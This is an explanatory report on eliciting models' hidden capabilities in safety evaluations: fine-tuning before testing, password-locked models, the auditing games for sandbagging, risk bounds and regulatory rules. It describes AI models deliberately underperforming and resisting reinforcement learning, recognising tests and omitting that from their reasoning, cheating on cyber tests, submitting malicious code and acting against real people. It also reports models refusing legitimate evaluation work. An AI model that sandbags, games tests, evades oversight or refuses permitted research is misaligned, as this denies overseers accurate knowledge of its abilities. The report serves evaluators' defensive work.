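Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions from each of 24 benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they used separate validation questions to choose the best version, then tested it on the benchmark. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models, which shows why few evaluators use the method.

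They wanted to know whether different benchmarks would then rank the models in the same order. Their measure was Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The average agreement between two benchmarks (Kendall's $\tau$) rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a share of $(1+\tau)/2$ of the model pairs in the same order, so on average they disagreed about roughly 24% of model pairs before the training and 12% after it.

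This suggests that much of the disagreement between ordinary benchmarks comes from how well each model happened to be prepared for each test. The result may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so we don't know whether the result holds for large agents.

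The method also differs from an ordinary benchmark in what it measures, which Zhang and colleagues say is a model's *potential*. That is useful to a company choosing a model to adapt. It is less useful to someone who will use the model without adapting it, because the method is designed to remove the advantage of any preparation the model already has.

### Does fine-tuning teach the ability?

Training a model before judging it, as Zhang and colleagues did and nostalgebraist proposes, may teach the ability instead of revealing it. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 examples, and a model could learn a lot from that many.

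Sometimes the better explanation is clearly that tuning reveals what a model already knows, rather than teaching it something new. In *Fine-Tune on the Format*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin study partly trained models, which often can't answer a multiple-choice question with the right letter. Brief tuning on the format can teach a model to answer with a letter, but it is unlikely to teach it much science.

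For harder tasks, the choice of training data matters a lot. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. If fine-tuning only revealed a fixed ability, any decent dataset should have given about the same score.

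One proposed method needs almost no reference answers. First, the model goes through reinforcement learning on a single solved example, which teaches it the format. Then it answers the benchmark's own questions many times, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often for each question. The choice of solved example changed the score by less than 1%.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong answers. The correct answer wins the vote, and training pushes its share up towards 100%. If a single wrong answer had 50%, training would push accuracy down towards zero. The method therefore gives the model hardly any new information about mathematics, but the score starts to measure how often the model's most common answer is right, which can be far above its pass@1. Models did almost equally well on questions held out of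 this training, so they weren't just settling on answers to the questions they had seen.

Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, those versions beat the base model by 27 points on average, but the gap almost disappeared after every model received the same preparation. A version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed ahead, which fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that learning from a stronger model can add abilities. Earlier studies showed that Qwen models are an unusually favourable case on mathematics, though the gains also shrank for the Llama models that Wang and Heckel tried.

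How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. It matters a lot if the evaluator wants to claim that a model already has an ability, so the evaluator should use as few examples as possible. If the worry is that criminals will fine-tune a model whose weights anyone can download, the objection hardly matters, because the criminals could teach the model too. The evaluator then needs to use about as much data and computing power as the criminals could. If outsiders can only reach a model through a company's interface, a score after heavy fine-tuning may overstate what they could do with it, but the score is still useful for investigating the separate worry that the model may be holding back.

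### Recovering abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test *sandbagging*. To study it, they need models whose real ability they know, so they train models that do badly unless the prompt contains a password. The model's score with the password shows what it can do, and a good elicitation method should reach that score without the password.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues compared several methods on two kinds of password-locked model, one of which they designed to be harder to elicit. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds, but activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the harder-to-elicit model. Combining methods helped, but the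 researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

Multiple-choice results can therefore make prompting look more dependable than it is. A model that is holding back on a multiple-choice question has only a few answers to choose from, while writing working code requires many correct decisions in a row. This may be why prompting did worse on code, though the difference in results could have other causes.

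Later work supports the recommendation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) matched its results by changing a model's internal activity directly, recovering 94–101% of the hidden ability in eleven locked models. Evaluators gain little from this in practice, because anyone able to use such a method could already fine-tune. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) makes this point about its own similar methods, which also require access to the weights.

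Reinforcement learning is less dependable than training on demonstrations. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to recover the abilities with reinforcement learning. The models successfully resisted, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes in a model's own attempts. Fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored the abilities, and monitoring the models' reasoning or actions could detect the behaviour.

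Reinforcement learning is the natural choice for long tasks because people may not be able to write good demonstrations of them. However, a flat reward curve could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it never tried.

### A test of the testers

The UK institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI studied whether evaluators could spot underperforming models under realistic conditions (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one task unless given a password. The other three did not underperform but had harmless oddities, such as using too many double negatives. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming.

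In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the five models. It classified one correctly. It suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, which was underperforming on many tasks, as the only one fit for release.

Cedar's mistakes looked like ones a weaker model might make. One question listed a clarinet, a flute, five trombones and several other items and asked for the number of musical instruments. Cedar answered 11 when given the password, but without it counted the five trombones as one instrument and answered 8.

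The blue team relied mostly on prompting. It tried worked examples and 16 system prompts, including some, such as Bible verses, that shouldn't have helped an honest model. But honest models often improved as much as the underperforming ones, or more. This isn't surprising, given how much irrelevant prompts helped in the tests by Batorski and colleagues. A model can do better with a strange prompt for many reasons, so the improvement is poor evidence that it was holding back.

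Monitors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to some of the harmless oddities. The blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task, it fine-tuned them on one correct solution written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. The team now classified two of the five models correctly, which is still worse than guessing. It ran out of time before it could train Oak, the second underperforming model, on a hacking task, the only task on which Oak underperformed. Later analysis showed that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 points.

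Training on a different task worked well for Cedar but didn't help with Oak. Training the models to stop refusing requests failed for both. An evaluator therefore needs at least one good demonstration of the actual task.

These results also show how hard it is to tell whether a method reveals a hidden ability or teaches a new one. Oak's password raised its score on the hacking task by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain didn't come from ability hidden behind the password. Honest models improved by up to 10 points on some question sets. At tic-tac-toe, many models rose to almost 100% after a single demonstration, because the opponent always plays the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. Some of the smaller gains may also be luck, since the team kept the training checkpoint that scored best on the test itself.

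An invented example shows what this means for detection. Suppose 5% of models underperform on purpose. A single demonstration raises the scores of 95% of those models by at least 10 points, and does the same for 30% of honest models. The chance that a model with such a gain was underperforming is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.30} \approx 0.14$$

So about six out of seven alarms would be false. But the evaluator can use the higher score without knowing which models were holding back. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on removing underperformance by training models on the task, while research on detecting it continues.

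The evidence is limited because both underperforming models came from the same Llama model and there was only one blue team. It might also be harder to get full performance from a model that held back for its own reasons than from one with a password, though such a model might be easier to catch if it had to reason about its plan to underperform in writing.

Other tests by the institute ask whether ordinary models underperform. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing up to December 2025. According to the law firm CMS, in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the institute found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when a prompt tells them to. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that no model in the tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.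 (The malicious code that Mythos 5 submitted in July 2026 came later, and was harmful conduct, not underperformance.)

There was evidence that models had the ability, but none that they used it unprompted. This is only partly reassuring, because the blue team's experience shows that testers can miss underperformance even when they look hard for it.

### When can elicitation limit risk?

A developer who wants to release a model needs an argument that the model will not be more capable in use than it was in testing. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post from Redwood Research, sets out what such an argument must contain. It first distinguishes two ways a model could be more dangerous than its test score indicates.

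People might get more out of the model than the testers did. To account for attackers, the developer can have a red team stand in for them, but has to show that the team is at least as capable as they are. The post gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists likely to try. No team can anticipate everything that the research community will later invent. The developer can repeat the tests as methods improve if the model stays on its own servers, but it can't undo a public release of the weights, whatever later tests show.

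The model might also perform better in use than in the test. The post describes two ways to rule this out, one of which is to prompt a *helpful-only* model, trained to assist with any request, even harmful ones. The developer lists the possible reasons for underperformance, such as reluctance to do harm, imitation of human limits, and sandbagging. Helpful-only training would probably remove reluctance, since it would also appear during that training. Sandbagging might appear only on the few tasks that matter most, so the developer needs separate evidence that it is unlikely.

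The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, and it depends on three claims:

- If the model underperforms on the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises underperformance.
- Training removes what it penalises.

Each claim can fail for ordinary reasons. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, the model might be holding back on only one of the other five, as Oak did on a single task. Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best method. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so training them to work like people could make them worse. If the graders can't tell excellent work from mediocre work, the reward won't penalise mediocre work.

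The post's remedy is to test the elicitation method on models with known hidden abilities, like the password-locked ones. These tests can also give a rough safety margin. Let $d$ be a model's score by default and $s$ its score after elicitation, and suppose the method recovered at least a share $r$ of the hidden ability in every locked model. If that carries over, the model's real ability $c$ is at most

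$$c = d + \frac{s - d}{r}$$

Suppose a model scores 20% by default and 41% after fine-tuning, and the danger threshold is 50%. If the method recovers at least 90% of hidden ability, the model's real ability is at most about 43%, which is below the threshold. If the method recovers only 60%, the limit is 55% and the developer can't rule out the danger. These limits are reliable only to the extent that the model resembles the locked models, which researchers built to underperform. The calculation also fails if elicitation doesn't change the score, because the formula then gives the default score as the limit, whatever recovery rate is assumed.

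When the post appeared, its author thought models weren't yet capable of targeted sandbagging, so prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. Jang and colleagues have since found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation. The models could do this reasoning but had only a weak tendency to act on it. A developer who relies on prompting alone therefore can't safely assume that a model is unable to hold back, and has to argue that it won't.

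### What outside evaluators lack

Most of the stronger methods need something that only the developer can provide. Even the UK institute, which is among the best-placed outside evaluators, relies on companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models.

An evaluator without training access is in the same position as the blue team in its first phase. Outside evaluators can't measure how much post-training added unless they have the base model. If they don't know which prompt format the developer used in training, they may choose a bad one without realising it. Supplying the opening of the answer (a prefill) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo's score by 38 points under an unfamiliar prompt, but evaluators can't try this if their interface doesn't accept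 prefills.

Refusals can leave a test without a result. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part. Evaluators can't tell from a refusal how well a model could do the work or whether it would sabotage it. Refusals also make tests of dangerous knowledge harder to interpret. If a model answers 50% of the questions correctly and declines 40%, the share it could answer correctly may be anywhere between 50% and 90%.

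Evaluators also have limited time and money, and an agent given too few tokens may not show what it can do. According to UK AISI's list of its work, the institute has released a tool, optstop, that stops repeating tasks once the estimate is precise and uses the remaining compute where uncertainty is high. This helps evaluators get more from a limited budget, but hard tasks still need long runs.

Better access also brings risks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off, because attackers might have the same. Agents acted against real people under those conditions in July 2026, and the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing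 around the start of October, with monitoring during the runs and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits could lower an agent's score if they remove something a real attacker would have, so evaluators should report them as part of the elicitation.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently, and agents are good at finding clues. In April 2026, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

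A model that recognises a test might underperform, but it might also try harder, as people often do in exams, or behave more carefully. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that how a model learns about its situation matters too. Models reasoned about holding back more often when they picked up the information indirectly from their environment than when they read it in the system prompt. Testers who supply this information only in a system prompt could therefore underestimate how often models consider holding back.

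Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but they can't prove that a model didn't notice it was being tested. They also can't rely on the model to mention the test in its written reasoning, since Mythos 5 identified an alignment test far more often when researchers asked than it did in its written reasoning. For capability tests, training the model on the task is probably the better safeguard, because it can restore an ability whether or not the model recognises the test. This doesn't work for tests of conduct, because training a model to behave well in the test would change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

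### What the rules require

The most explicit duty is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps companies that sign it show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation for models that could pose systemic risks. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects people to use it. Examples include adapting test-time compute, rate limits, tools, harnesses, fine-tuning and prompts.

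Under the code, one model may therefore need more than one kind of test. It is less clear how much elicitation is enough. "State of the art" elicitation doesn't mean a fixed number of tokens or demonstrations, but the evidence from locked models suggests it should usually include fine-tuning.

As an exception, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets signatories use less advanced methods where these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. That could be reasonable for a small model that is far below an already tested one in every respect. A low score from a simple prompt shouldn't qualify, because it can't conclusively rule out an ability.

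Britain has developed detailed methods but has little power to impose them. Under the AI Security Institute's protocol, its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, keep test questions out of any training data, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also record methods that didn't work, and consider how much skill, knowledge and computing power different attackers would have. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it is not seeking to impose requirements on companies.

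In July 2026, an international network of government institutes, including those of the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, finished its first joint guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance, which is not binding, advises evaluators to define the objective first, then improve the elicitation step by step until it measures the performance relevant to that objective. It also covers settings, scoring and logs, so that different evaluators' results are comparable.

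Developers also set their own rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and every policy in the original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. Under such a policy, further safeguards depend on a model's score, so weak elicitation can keep a capable model's score below the threshold. Companies' actual testing practices are only partly public. The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers eight developers and notes that one of them reports flexible token limits in its cyber tests and results over five attempts in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

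METR can't require anything of developers, but its harness study is a useful standard for others. The study varied both the harness and the token budget.

The European code puts a duty on the company, which has the access needed for good elicitation but also benefits from a low score. Outside evaluators have less interest in a low score, but also less access. Appendix 3.5 of the code, which covers independent external evaluators, partly addresses this. To add much, these evaluators would need to be able to fine-tune the model, or at least have the developer fine-tune it on tasks they choose.

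### A reporting checklist

A reader can only judge a capability score if the evaluator reports how hard they tried. These details matter most:

- The purpose of the test, and whose skills and resources the elicitation imitates. In the example at the start, 30%, 45% and 60% were each the right answer to a different question.
- The exact model and the access. Readers need to know whether the evaluator could train it, whether it was a helpful-only version, and which safety filters were on.
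- Every prompt style tried, including the failures, and the questions used to choose the winner. The best of ten equally good prompts can look about 5 points better than it is.
- The harness, tools, effort level and token budget, with results for at least two budgets. If the score is still rising at the larger one, it isn't an upper bound.
- The number of attempts, whether the agent learned which attempts had succeeded, and scores for a single try as well as for the best of several.
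- The number of refusals, separately from wrong answers.
- A check of the scoring by someone who reads a sample of failed answers. Even METR's own code had rejected some correct answers.
- A check of the successes too. All five frontier models in one set of UK cyber tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and a stolen answer says nothing about skill.
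- The data and number of examples used in any fine-tuning, with the gain that the same training gives a comparison model. Without that, readers can't tell Cedar's recovery from a memorised game of tic-tac-toe.
- Any sign that the model recognised the test, and how the evaluator looked for it.
- For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, how much hidden ability the same method recovered in models where the answer was known, and how far the score is below the threshold.

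Publishing some of this could help attackers or leak test questions into training data. Canada's AI safety institute argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as weapons-related questions and ways around safeguards. Evaluators who follow this advice can still publish almost everything on this list, since details like token budgets and refusal counts aren't sensitive.
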